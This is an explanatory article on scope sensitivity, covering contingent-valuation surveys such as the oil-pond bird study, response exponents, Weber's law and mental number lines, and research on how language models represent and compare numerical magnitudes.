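# Scope sensitivity: keeping track of orders of magnitude in quantities, probabilities and impacts

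## What scope sensitivity is and how it is measured

Scope sensitivity is how much a judgment changes with the size of the thing it concerns. Much of the evidence comes from contingent valuation, a survey method in which economists ask people what they would pay for goods that no market sells, such as clean lakes or surviving wildlife. In the standard example, from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) told visitors to two shopping malls in Georgia that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked what they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. Each visitor read that either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year, and the average answers for the three groups were $80, $78 and $88.

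Scope is the size of what people are judging, which in this question is the number of birds. In other questions it may be a number of lives, a sum of money, a probability or a span of time. These quantities can differ so much that it helps to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The number of orders of magnitude between two quantities is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. So 2,000 and 200,000 birds are two orders of magnitude apart, while $80 and $88 are about 0.04 of an order apart.

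Scope neglect, also called scope insensitivity, occurs when a judgment changes little or not at all with scope, even though it should. Some judgments don't need to depend on scope. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes an experiment with invented product-liability cases, in which people found a company's behaviour equally outrageous whether the harm was severe or mild. They weren't making a mistake, because one can judge conduct without knowing its consequences.

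### The response exponent

To compare one survey with another, it helps to put the strength of the response into a single number. Suppose that

response = a × quantity^b

where a sets the general level of the answers and b, the response exponent, sets how strongly they follow the quantity. Dividing the response at one quantity by the response at another removes a, and taking logarithms leaves

b = ln(response₂ / response₁) / ln(quantity₂ / quantity₁)

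For the birds, the exponent is ln(88/80) / ln(100), or 0.095 / 4.605, which is about 0.02. A proportional response would give 1. The exponent is the number of orders of magnitude by which the response grows for each order of magnitude added to the quantity.

| Response exponent | A hundredfold larger quantity multiplies the response by | An $80 answer becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $80 |
| 0.02 | 1.1 | $88 |
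| 0.5 | 10 | $800 |
| 1 | 100 | $8,000 |

With an exponent of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in quantity raises the dollar amount only tenfold, which is a tenth of a proportional response, not half. The shortfall widens as the range of quantities grows.

The calculation for the birds uses only the two outer groups, but including the middle group would not change the result. On a logarithmic scale, 20,000 lies exactly halfway between 2,000 and 200,000, so a line fitted through all three averages has the same slope. Averages are easier to use than individual answers because 146 of the 855 usable answers were $0, and zero has no logarithm. The medians were $25 in all three groups, which gives an exponent of exactly 0. With standard deviations between $132 and $187 in groups of fewer than 300 people, the 95% range around the estimate of 0.02 is roughly −0.05 to 0.10. The true exponent is therefore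 far below 1, but the data are too noisy to show whether it is slightly above zero.

The percentage increase in what people would pay can mislead because, unlike the exponent, it doesn't account for how much the quantity changed. Kahneman and colleagues collect results from several other surveys. Residents of four western US states valued protecting all 57 local wilderness areas only 28% more than protecting one, which gives an exponent of 0.06. British respondents would pay 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries, which gives an exponent of 0.23. In a survey on chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold rise in the risk of death raised the average payment from $3.78 to $15.23. This is a fourfold increase, but the exponent is 0.22, about the same as for the road injuries.

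The exponent only makes sense when the larger option contains more of the same thing. Kahneman and colleagues criticise a survey about pollution in Los Angeles harbour for this reason. People offered more to help two fish species and two bird species, the peregrine falcon and the bald eagle, than to help the fish alone. They may have done so because they cared more about eagles than about white croaker, or because more species were involved, and the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

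Economists call this exponent the scope elasticity of willingness to pay, but for a long time they mostly reported the result of a scope test, which checks whether people offer a statistically significant amount more for the larger good. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, point out that passing this test does not show that the increase is big enough, and found that for the vast majority of published studies it was impossible to tell whether it was. With answers as scattered as those about the birds, a survey of around 4,000 people per group could detect an exponent of 0.02 and pass the test, while a small survey could fail it with an exponent many times higher. The test does bear on the strongest criticism of these surveys, which Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, describes as the claim that people will not pay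 more for more of a good, meaning that the exponent is zero. Most of the surveys above refute that claim but still show a very weak response.

### Three failures that look alike

An exponent near zero means that the answers barely change with the size of the quantity, but it doesn't show why. Information about size can be lost in at least three places between reading the question and giving an answer.

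People may skim or forget the quantity in a question, or answer a simpler question instead. In *Embedding Effects*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1993) studied embedding, the tendency to give a good about the same value as a larger package that contains it. They asked survey respondents to describe the scenario they had just heard, and the respondents often got key details wrong. There was less embedding when the researchers reinterpreted the answers based on the questions respondents thought they had answered, which suggests that some apparent scope neglect is a sensible answer to a misunderstood question.

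A person may also register a quantity's size without valuing it. They could agree that 200,000 is a hundred times 2,000 and still care no more about the larger number. A brain-imaging study, *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, fits this pattern. Twenty-five people had their brains scanned while they read headlines about danger to anything from one life to tens of thousands, and comparable headlines about money. Neural responses rose with the amount of money at risk. As the number of lives at risk grew, responses fell for lives in the participants' own country, and rose and then fell for lives abroad. The response to money suggests that participants were not ignoring figures in general, but the sample was small and brain activity is an indirect sign of what people value.

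Finally, someone may value the difference but leave it out of the answer. A respondent might think 200,000 dead birds a far worse loss than 2,000 and still write $25, because that seems a normal amount to give to a good cause. The form of the answer can hide the judgment. In the product-liability experiments, the size of the defendant company had a large effect on the damages people awarded in dollars, but none on how severely they said it should be punished. Someone who saw only the punishment ratings would have concluded that people ignored the company's size.

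Language models raise the same problem. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), researchers told language-model agents how many participants in a population of 40, 200 or 1,000 had reported a partner for bad conduct. The agents' responses changed with the number of reports, but the researchers detected no further effect of population size, even though five participants make up 12.5% of the smallest population and 0.5% of the largest. The replies alone don't show whether the models failed to take in the population size, took it in but gave it no importance, or gave it importance that didn't affect their decision.

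Researchers need extra questions to tell these failures apart. Asking people to repeat the figure checks whether they registered it. Asking which of two losses is worse, and by how much, gives better evidence of whether they value the difference. Changing the form of the answer, from dollars to a rating or from a rating to a choice, can show whether the original form obscured what they thought. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since a clearer display of the number may help someone who missed it but will do little for someone who read it correctly and was unmoved.

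### Separate groups or one person

Measuring scope sensitivity requires answers about at least two quantities. Someone who offers $80 for 2,000 birds may be scaling the offer in proportion to the number of birds or ignoring the number completely, and that answer alone is consistent with both. Researchers can randomly assign people to groups that are each asked about a different quantity, so that the groups are otherwise alike, or they can ask the same person about several quantities. In the first design, each person judges one option alone, which psychologists call separate evaluation. The second often becomes joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side.

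The two designs regularly give different results. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people rated how much help various charity projects needed. When they saw the projects together, they gave the one farthest from its funding goal 5.92 and the one closest to its goal 4.70. When separate groups rated the projects, the averages were 5.84 and 5.59, a difference that chance could explain. The needier project scored about the same both times, but the nearly funded one scored lower when people could compare it with a needier one.

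Kahneman and colleagues report that people who judge several cases of varying size show some response to size in every area they reviewed, including areas where separate groups who each judge only one size show almost none. One reason is that a quantity is hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 20,000 bird deaths a year is a lot. A second figure gives them a standard for comparison, and it also signals that the researcher wants them to attend to the number. Kahneman and colleagues warn that a response to size when a survey draws attention to it does not show that people respond to size otherwise, or that they respond by the right amount.

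Comparing separate groups can mislead because each group may judge by a different standard. In a well-known demonstration, one group rated the size of the number 9 and another the number 221, on a scale from 1 to 10, and 9 was rated larger. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, showed that this result came from the scale, since about half of the people who saw a 9 answered "9". On a slider without numbers, 221 was rated larger. But the slider also produced reversals that the scale could not explain. People rated 9 as larger than 009, and −2 as larger than 2, although nobody in either group believed that −2 exceeds 2. Presumably people who saw −2 thought of a range that includes negative numbers, where −2 is not so small.

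This is a concern for ratings, where "very large" means large for its kind. Dollar amounts are only somewhat safer, even though a dollar is the same in every group. When Kahneman and colleagues asked about a rise in bone marrow cancer among the elderly, people offered an average of $69 if the question came first and $109 if it followed a question about damaged coral reefs.

Studies that compare the two designs in people usually test different people in each. A language model can answer each question in a fresh prompt, without seeing the others, and then answer them all in one prompt. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used this approach to ask models how good or bad wins and losses between £0.20 and £12 would feel. Across nine models that rated each amount in its own prompt, the exponents ran from 0.01 to 0.37. For the two models that took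 every version of the test, the exponents were about 0.16 to 0.20 in separate prompts, 0.34 to 0.56 when the models could see their own earlier ratings, and 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated all the amounts together. The same model's ratings can therefore appear almost unaffected by quantity or almost proportional to it, depending on the design.

Separate evaluation better predicts how people will react to a news story or an appeal that mentions one number, while joint evaluation comes closer to what they would say after seeing the alternatives. Neither design gives the one true figure, so a reported exponent means little unless the reader knows which design produced it.

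### When a proportional response would be wrong

An exponent below 1 is not necessarily an error. Whether the value of an outcome should grow in proportion to its size is debatable, but even if it should, a lower exponent is right for some questions.

Probabilities are the clearest case, because they cannot exceed 1. Suppose each machine in a plant has an independent 5% chance of failing this year. The chance of at least one failure is 5% with one machine and 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, with a hundred. Scaling in proportion to the number of machines would give an impossible 500%. The correct exponent over that range is 0.65. Proportional scaling is a good approximation as long as the total probability stays small. If each machine instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure among a hundred is 0.995%, and the correct exponent is almost exactly 1.

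A household's budget limits how much it can pay. If its payments rose in proportion to the number of birds, a household that offers $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 and $80,000 for two million. The bird researchers discarded any answer above a quarter of the respondent's income, which would have ruled out $8,000 from anyone earning less than $32,000. Given such limits, economists have no agreed figure for how large an exponent a survey should find. In *Scope elasticity and economic significance in discrete choice experiments*, Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues measured values between 0.18 and 0.46 for Norwegians' preferences about renewable energy. They judged these values adequate but said that no universal benchmark exists.

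A limited budget is a poor explanation for the bird results, though. Kahneman and colleagues reject income as an explanation for results of this kind because the sums are so small. A household able to spare $88 for 200,000 birds could have made its offers proportional by giving 88 cents for 2,000.

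## How people and language models represent the size of a number

Visitors who offered about $88 to save 200,000 birds may not have grasped how large that number was. If people store large numbers imprecisely or in compressed form, this could weaken their response to scale before they decide what a bird is worth. For nearly two centuries, psychologists have studied how people represent size, and researchers now apply some of the same tests to language models.

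### Weber's law

Under Weber's law, named after the nineteenth-century scientist Ernst Heinrich Weber, the smallest difference that a person can notice between two quantities is a fixed fraction of their size:

ΔS / S = k

Here S is the quantity, ΔS is the smallest noticeable difference, and k is the Weber fraction. Without counting, someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can barely tell 10 dots from 12, or 100 from 120, but sees no difference between 100 and 102. Frank and colleagues (2012) describe how infants and other animals track up to three or four objects individually and estimate larger sets with an error proportional to the size of the set. Adults appear to fall back on the same abilities when they have no words for numbers.

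Something similar happens with written digits. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer timed people as they picked the larger of two digits, and found that they answered faster when the difference between the digits was larger. People know that 9 is larger than 8, so their slower answers for close digits suggest that they turn the symbols into a rough sense of size before comparing them.

There are two common explanations. On the logarithmic mental number line, equal ratios are equally far apart, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 100 to 1,000, and every position is equally blurred. The rival account, which Odic and colleagues (2024) describe as a popular one, keeps the numbers evenly spaced but makes the blur grow in proportion to the number. Let w be the size of the blur as a fraction of the number, and r the ratio of the larger number to the smaller. The gap between the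 two numbers, measured in standard deviations of their combined blur, is then roughly

logarithmic line: ln r / (w√2)

evenly spaced line: (r − 1) / (w√(1 + r²))

In both formulas, the two numbers appear only as a ratio. Both accounts therefore predict Weber's law, so it is hard to choose between them by looking at which pairs of numbers people confuse.

### Why logarithmic spacing can be efficient

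Suppose a system has only 30 distinguishable levels with which to record any number from 1 to 1,000. Even spacing would put 27 of the levels between 100 and 1,000 and leave less than one for everything from 1 to 10. That is a waste if small numbers come up much more often than large ones. A noiseless system with a fixed number of levels conveys the most information when it uses them all equally often, so it should pack levels densely where numbers are common. If the frequency of a number n is proportional to 1/n, the best position for n on the internal scale is

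position(n) ∝ ∫ (1/n) dn = ln n

which is a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold range gets 10 of the 30 levels, and neighbouring levels differ by a constant ratio, as Weber's law requires. This is the efficient-coding argument, and biologists have found codes that fit it in systems as different as the light-sensitive cells of flies and the number-sensitive neurons of monkeys.

In this argument, every confusion between levels counts as equally bad. A system that had to get the total number of deaths right, for example, would do better to use more levels for large numbers, where a mistake changes the total more. Logarithmic spacing is efficient for conveying which number came up, but may not be best for deciding how to respond to it.

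Language models can be used to test the argument, because they lack a brain's energy limits but still learn from text in which small numbers are common. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in half a million web documents. Their frequency fell as n^−0.77, somewhat more slowly than 1/n. Cacioli considers any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 close enough to produce roughly logarithmic spacing. But if every level is used equally often, 0.77 gives a power curve, n^0.23, with about 18% of the levels between 1 and 10, 30% between 10 and 100, and 51% between 100 and 1,000. That is much more compressed than even spacing but noticeably less compressed than a logarithm.

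### A million halfway to a billion

Psychologists often test the mental number line by giving people a line with a number at each end and asking them to mark where a third number belongs. *Development of the Mental Number Line Representation of Numbers 0–10* describes Robert Siegler and John Opfer's classic finding that second graders placed numbers logarithmically on a line from 0 to 1,000 but more evenly on a line from 0 to 100. Adults spaced numbers evenly up to 1,000. With practice or feedback, children learn to space numbers evenly over larger and larger ranges.

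Adults keep some of the compression. In *Multiple spatial representations of number* (2009), adults estimated the midpoint between two numbers without calculating, and their answers showed signs of both a compressed and an even scale. A curve that looks logarithmic may also result from unfamiliarity with the numerals. Many kindergartners can't name written numerals above 10, and Chesney and Matthews (2013) cite the suggestion that such children group unfamiliar numerals together at the "big" end of the line, which produces a similar curve. Adults' placements also curve when the notation is unfamiliar, even in ranges that they normally space evenly.

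Many adults misjudge how a million compares with a billion. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked adult Americans to place numbers between a thousand and a trillion on a line. About half placed them linearly. Nearly all the others put 1 million about halfway between 1 thousand and 1 billion, although on a linear scale it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, a Nautilus article about this research, reports that about 35% of people show this pattern.

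The midpoint is also where a logarithmic line would put a million, but these people were not using one. On each side of the million they spaced numbers evenly, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were three steps of the same length. The difference shows up in where other numbers would go on a line from 1 thousand to 1 billion:

| Number | Evenly spaced line | Logarithmic line | Line split at a million |
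|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.05% of the way | 45% | 25% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 67% | 50.5% |
| 500 million | 50% | 95% | 75% |

On the split line, a tenfold increase from 1 million to 10 million barely changes a number's position. People who use it do well with pairs such as 2 million and 800 million, which share the word "million", but many of them treat 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. Writing the numbers out with all their zeros doesn't help, according to Nautilus. In a follow-up, *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation* (2016), Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar looked for jumps in placement and response time at the points where one number word changes to the next. The results suggested that these category boundaries affect more people than the minority identified in 2013.

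These mistakes seem to carry over into opinions about policy. In the 2013 study, people who split the line were more optimistic about political strategies that would achieve very little. Nautilus gives the example of the US National Science Foundation, which received about $7.5 billion in 2016, or 0.2% of the $3.54 trillion in federal spending. That will seem like a large share to anyone who thinks a billion is close to a trillion.

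Very large numbers may be harder to tell apart than even a logarithmic line predicts. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, asked 392 people to rate how effective a Covid-19 relief measure would be, from 0 to 100. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, others about a payment to each taxpayer of either $1,200 or $24,000. The larger amount is 20 times the smaller in both cases, so the two amounts should be equally far apart on a logarithmic line. But the larger payment scored 36 points higher than the smaller, and the larger package only 10.

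Factors other than the numerals probably explain part of that gap. A household can easily picture what it would do with $24,000, and a national package pays for much besides cheques. A later experiment in the same paper controlled for familiarity by pricing government programmes in "capitol domes", an invented unit worth $20 million. People who had seen costs in domes later ranked an average of 19.9 of 28 pairs of programmes correctly from memory, compared with 18.3 for people who had seen dollars and 14 expected from guessing. Smaller numerals seem easier to remember, even in an unfamiliar unit, but the benefit was modest.

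### The geometry of numbers inside language models

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. It revises this list over many steps, called layers. If the activations for "20" resemble those for "30" more than those for "900", they carry some information about size, and researchers can measure how the activations for different numbers are spaced.

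Cacioli ran four tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first measured the spacing of numbers, the second checked whether the models confuse numbers as Weber's law predicts, the third checked whether precision falls as numbers grow, and the fourth altered the activations to see whether the answers changed.

To test spacing, Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into simple sentences and measured the distance between the activations for every pair. The distances followed the ratio between two numbers much better than the difference between them. Durations from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres gave the same pattern. Across both models, all three kinds of quantity and the 16 later layers, the correlations with logarithmic spacing ranged from .68 to .96. (The .68 is reported as a correlation in the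 paper's abstract but as a share of variance explained in its body.) For numbers in the best layers of Llama, the correlation was .93 to .96 with logarithmic spacing and .51 to .69 with even spacing.

When Cacioli fitted a power curve to the distances, the exponent was about 0.01, so the compression was extreme and practically logarithmic. This exponent describes the spacing of activations, whereas the response exponent describes answers. It is far below the 0.23 that the equal-use rule would give for the number frequencies in the web documents. Cacioli suggests that a model has to compress numbers to fit them into a space that it also needs for everything else in language. The frequency of small numbers may well be part of the explanation, but showing this would require training models on text with different number frequencies and checking whether the spacing changes.

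Results on precision were mixed. The efficient-coding argument implies that neighbouring numbers should be represented closer together as they grow. Llama's activations for numbers showed the change Cacioli predicted in 31 of its 33 layers, but Mistral's did not, and neither model's activations for lengths showed it.

### Even spacing, logarithms and digits

Other researchers describe numbers in language models differently. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, a 2025 paper by Fangwei Zhu, Damai Dai and Zhifang Sui, used probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity out of a language model's activations. Cacioli takes the result as evidence for even spacing. Amit Levy and Mor Geva argued in the same year that models represent each digit separately, arranged around a circle so that 9 sits next to 0, and don't store the number's overall size.

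Much of the disagreement over spacing comes from the word "linearly". A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations. If some weighted sum equals the logarithm of the number, the model encodes the logarithm linearly, but the numbers are still logarithmically spaced along the direction defined by those weights. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, interpret the paper by Zhu and colleagues as showing that the logarithm is encoded linearly.

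The range of numbers tested matters too, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. A logarithmic scale from 100 to 110 puts 105 at 51% of the way along, close to the 50% that even spacing would give, but one from 1 to 1,000 puts 500 at 90%. Probes also have many adjustable weights. Cacioli's had 4,096 to fit 26 numbers and fitted them perfectly in every layer, so a good fit is weak evidence about spacing.

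In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found that two ways of measuring how language models space numbers gave different results. They took numbers close to successive powers of ten and projected the activations of six models onto a single line, chosen in two ways. On their index, 1 means logarithmic spacing and 10 means even spacing. The index ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 on the line along which the activations varied most, and from 1.15 to 14.87 on the line that best tracked the numbers themselves. They also tested strings of random letters, to check that the pattern didn't come from longer numbers having more tokens. In one model, Pythia-2.8B, the index was 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers, so length may account for some of the apparent compression there.

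Cacioli's results are weaker evidence against the digit account than they seem. In that study, logarithmic size explained 55–63% of the variation in distances, while the number of digits explained only 8–15%. But measuring the effect of how many digits a number has doesn't test whether the digits themselves are represented. The test could hardly reveal a code for last digits, because all but one of its numbers above 9 ended in 0. Cacioli also planned to search for repeating patterns only if the other curves fitted badly, and they never did.

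Researchers who did look for repeating patterns found them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that probes could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly from eight models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, which helps with exact arithmetic but carries no information about size, because 9 and 109 both end in 9.

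Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a model can hold both a number's rough logarithmic size and its exact digits. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found two kinds of neurons that responded strongly to a number's size in all 17 models they studied, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Some became steadily more or less active as numbers grew, and others peaked at a particular value. When Wu and colleagues selected neurons by how well a straight line fitted their activity, they found only the steady kind, because a neuron that peaks in the middle fits a straight line badly. A different selection rule found both kinds. In several model families, many of the peaked neurons responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they weren't just recognising particular digits.

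### From activations to answers

A model may represent the size of a number in its activations but still fail to use it. Cacioli asked the models which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 75% when the numbers differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, though the 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.36 is wide. Mistral had the same logarithmic spacing but a Weber fraction of 0.53, and the difference between the numbers predicted its errors better than their ratio did.

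Mistral also scored 50% when choosing between two ordinary numerals, because it kept picking the option in the same position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral's training never connected the activations to the answer. But both models scored above 97% at comparing numerals with different prompts in another part of the study, so the wording may partly explain Mistral's low score. Both models were at chance with durations and lengths. Those questions mixed units, as in comparing a year with 200 days, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than comparing sizes. Cacioli did not run the planned follow-up with a single unit.

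Cacioli tested which activations affect the answer by shifting them along the direction that best tracked size. In an early layer of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. In the later layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had hardly more effect than a random shift. The contrast was much weaker in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of a random shift in the early layer and 2.3 times in the later one. Later layers could also use size in a way that a shift along one straight direction would not disturb. Still, behaviour should not be inferred from the geometry of the activations, because the logarithmic pattern may play little part in the comparison.

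Yuchi and colleagues found a much larger gap between activations and answers. They asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", and trained probes on the models' activations. In Mistral-7B, a probe recovered the size of a number with a typical error of 2.3% in these artificial questions and 19% in scientific papers. Another kind of probe, which read the activations at the end of the question, picked the larger number 93.5–98.9% of the time. The models themselves answered correctly only 50–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

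The numbers in the question had almost no effect on two of the models' answers. Each question came after one worked example, and swapping the two numbers in that example made Llama-2-7B switch from always choosing one position to always choosing the other. Mistral-7B behaved similarly, though less consistently.

GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, got 94.2% of the mixed-notation questions right, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 92.1%. Both models made mistakes at all ratios, but most often when the numbers were close. Even with several worked examples, their accuracy was only 75–85% for numbers within about 7% of each other.

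The comparison between probes and answers favours the probes, which learned from 8,000 pairs labelled with the right answer, while the models had seen a single example. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on the same 8,000 pairs, their average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, not far below the probes' 96.4%. Much of the original gap therefore reflects how little training the models had on the task.

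In another version of the fine-tuning, Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe together with the model and penalised wrong answers from both. This pushed the model to make the comparison easier to read from its activations, and average accuracy rose further, to 94.8%. Six of the seven models improved, three of them only slightly or moderately, and Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. The researchers conclude that better internal representations lead to better answers. The result fits that view, but they did not alter the activations while a model was answering, so they can't show how the model used them. Models whose early layers gave the best probe results also tended to answer best. That agrees with Cacioli's finding that early layers matter more, and a representation that forms only in the last layers may come too late for the model to use.

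Quantities in different units are also hard to compare. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model has to combine each number with its unit, and the larger number belongs to the shorter length. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on such questions. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply when they were close.

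Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict which answer one 4-billion-parameter model would favour. When the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, their true ratio predicted only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while which numeral was larger and which unit was larger together predicted 76%. The model apparently used the numerals and units as separate clues instead of converting both lengths to a common unit. This works when the clues agree or one is much stronger, but it can fail when they conflict.

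An error in a unit can easily change an answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), 265 of the 301 remaining wrong answers in a unit-conversion test were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. In some cases the model had calculated a length in centimetres but labelled it metres. The digits were correct, so a reader who checks only the digits will miss the error.

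The same study shows that careless scoring can make correct answers look like such errors. When models answered in scientific notation, strict automatic scoring marked Mistral Small 4 correct on 0.5% of questions and GPT-OSS-20B on 1.7%. After the researchers allowed for differences in how the models wrote the numbers, the scores were 99.6% and 98.8%.

Most of the models in these experiments are small. The studies that compare activations with answers used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't probe GPT-4.1 because OpenAI does not release its activations. Larger open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, contain information about numbers that a probe can read, but this doesn't show how well they use it. Some of the human-like pattern still appears in recent work. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (October 2026), a model's accuracy at picking the larger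 of two three-digit numbers fell from 97% when one was half the other to 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026, and the error rates above are a poor guide to them because a model that reasons before it answers can write both numbers in the same notation and compare them digit by digit.

### Why compression does not explain neglect

A logarithmic scale preserves the order of numbers and their ratios. If a mind or a model stores 2,000 as 3.3 and 200,000 as 5.3, the difference of 2 means a factor of 100. Only blur can destroy that information, and ordinary blur is far too small to do so. With w = 0.2 in the formulas for Weber's law, the two numbers are about 16 standard deviations apart on the logarithmic line and 5 on the evenly spaced one. Even rough guesses about the world are usually off by less than a factor of 100. In *Real-world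 estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, participants' typical error was about 0.36 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.3.

Someone could base an offer on the compressed number without undoing the compression. If people paid in proportion to the logarithm of the number of birds, so that a single bird was worth nothing, an $80 offer for 2,000 birds would become $128 for 200,000. That is a very weak response, with an exponent of about 0.1, but the $48 increase is still six times the one the survey found. A different starting point for the scale would change the figure, because a logarithmic number line doesn't determine how many dollars each step is worth. That depends on how people value the birds or how they choose an answer.

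Compression also can't explain why the same numbers produce different responses in different settings. The models in Marks and Vollberg's test responded almost in proportion to wins and losses when they rated all the amounts together, so they must have been able to detect the differences that barely affected their ratings when they rated each amount separately.

Representation is a better explanation for some narrower mistakes. A person who places a million halfway along a line from zero to a billion has misjudged a ratio before valuing anything, and so has a model that mistakes centimetres for metres. Clearer notation or a common unit may help in those cases. The bird survey used plain numerals, all far below a million, and people who can place such numbers correctly on a line may still offer the same $25 whichever number of birds they are given.

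## Why concern and willingness to pay hardly grow with quantity

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people who understand the numbers still barely respond to them, while many economists who rely on surveys blame badly designed questions. Both sides usually cite the bird study, and its details matter for deciding between them.

### What the bird study asked

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage with a contingent valuation survey, and it paid Desvousges and colleagues to test whether such surveys are accurate. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test easily.

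In May and June 1991, 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area filled in the bird questionnaire. Atlanta lies outside the Central Flyway, the migration route the birds follow, so few shoppers were likely to watch or hunt them. The shoppers read that a new federal rule would make the owners of the oil ponds install the nets, and that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year.

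The researchers left out 350 questionnaires. Of these, 206 had no figure, 95 had $0 entered as a protest (because the respondent thought the oil companies should pay, for example), and 49 had amounts the researchers considered implausible. Among the remaining answers, they found no statistically significant difference between any two of the three groups.

Each version gave the number of deaths and its share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the flyway. People in focus groups for an earlier study had often worked out percentages themselves, so the researchers supplied them. They described 2,000 deaths as "much less than 1 percent" of the birds, 20,000 as "less than 1 percent" and 200,000 as "about 2 percent".

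Critics say this wording spoiled the test. Someone who went by the percentages had little reason to distinguish 2,000 deaths from 20,000, and could have concluded that even 200,000 would not endanger the population. The objection is strong for the two smaller numbers but weaker for the largest, because "about 2 percent" is at least twice "less than 1 percent", yet the average offer was only 13% higher. The wording also can't explain the weak responses in other surveys, such as those on wilderness areas and road injuries.

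The nets may have caused a separate problem. When the researchers tested early drafts, many people guessed what the programme would cost instead of deciding what it was worth to them. The researchers added a sentence in bold type to discourage this, but anyone who still answered that way had no reason to offer more for 200,000 birds, since every version described the ponds and nets in the same way.

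David Schkade and John Payne later gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who thought aloud as they answered. They too found no significant effect of the number of birds. Carson reanalysed their data and argued that a few very large offers had hidden a real response:

| Bird deaths a year | Actual share of the flyway's birds | Average offer in the malls | Average offer when thinking aloud | Thinking aloud, without the two largest offers |
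|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02% | $80 | $84 | $54 |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | $78 | $62 | $62 |
| 200,000 | 2.4% | $88 | $122 | $88 |

Without the two largest offers, the averages rise with the number of birds. Carson also found a statistically significant rise using the logarithms of all the offers. Even so, a rise from $54 to $88 for a hundredfold increase in birds gives a response exponent of only 0.11. After trimming the extreme answers, Carson found a significant trend in the mall data too, but still counted that study as evidence of insensitivity, provided a quick survey of shoppers can be trusted.

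### Judging by a typical bird

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that readers of the bird question picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that their feeling about this image determines how much they offer to pay. The image is much the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die. They call this "judgment by prototype" and call the resulting disregard for quantity "extension neglect".

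People similarly seem to give little weight to how long an experience lasts. When they look back on a painful medical procedure, they tend to judge it by a typical moment. The ending strongly affects which moment seems typical, so adding a period of milder pain at the end can make the whole procedure seem less bad, even though it adds to the total pain.

In an unpublished experiment, Kahneman and Ritov told people that the population of a species, such as dolphins, had fallen by a certain percentage in a nature preserve. They varied the percentage and the appeal of the species. Some people rated how important the problem was, and others decided how much of a $40 contribution to divert from a general environmental fund to that species. Both the species and the size of the decline affected the answers, but the effects were additive, so a steeper decline raised contributions by about the same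 amount for popular and unpopular animals.

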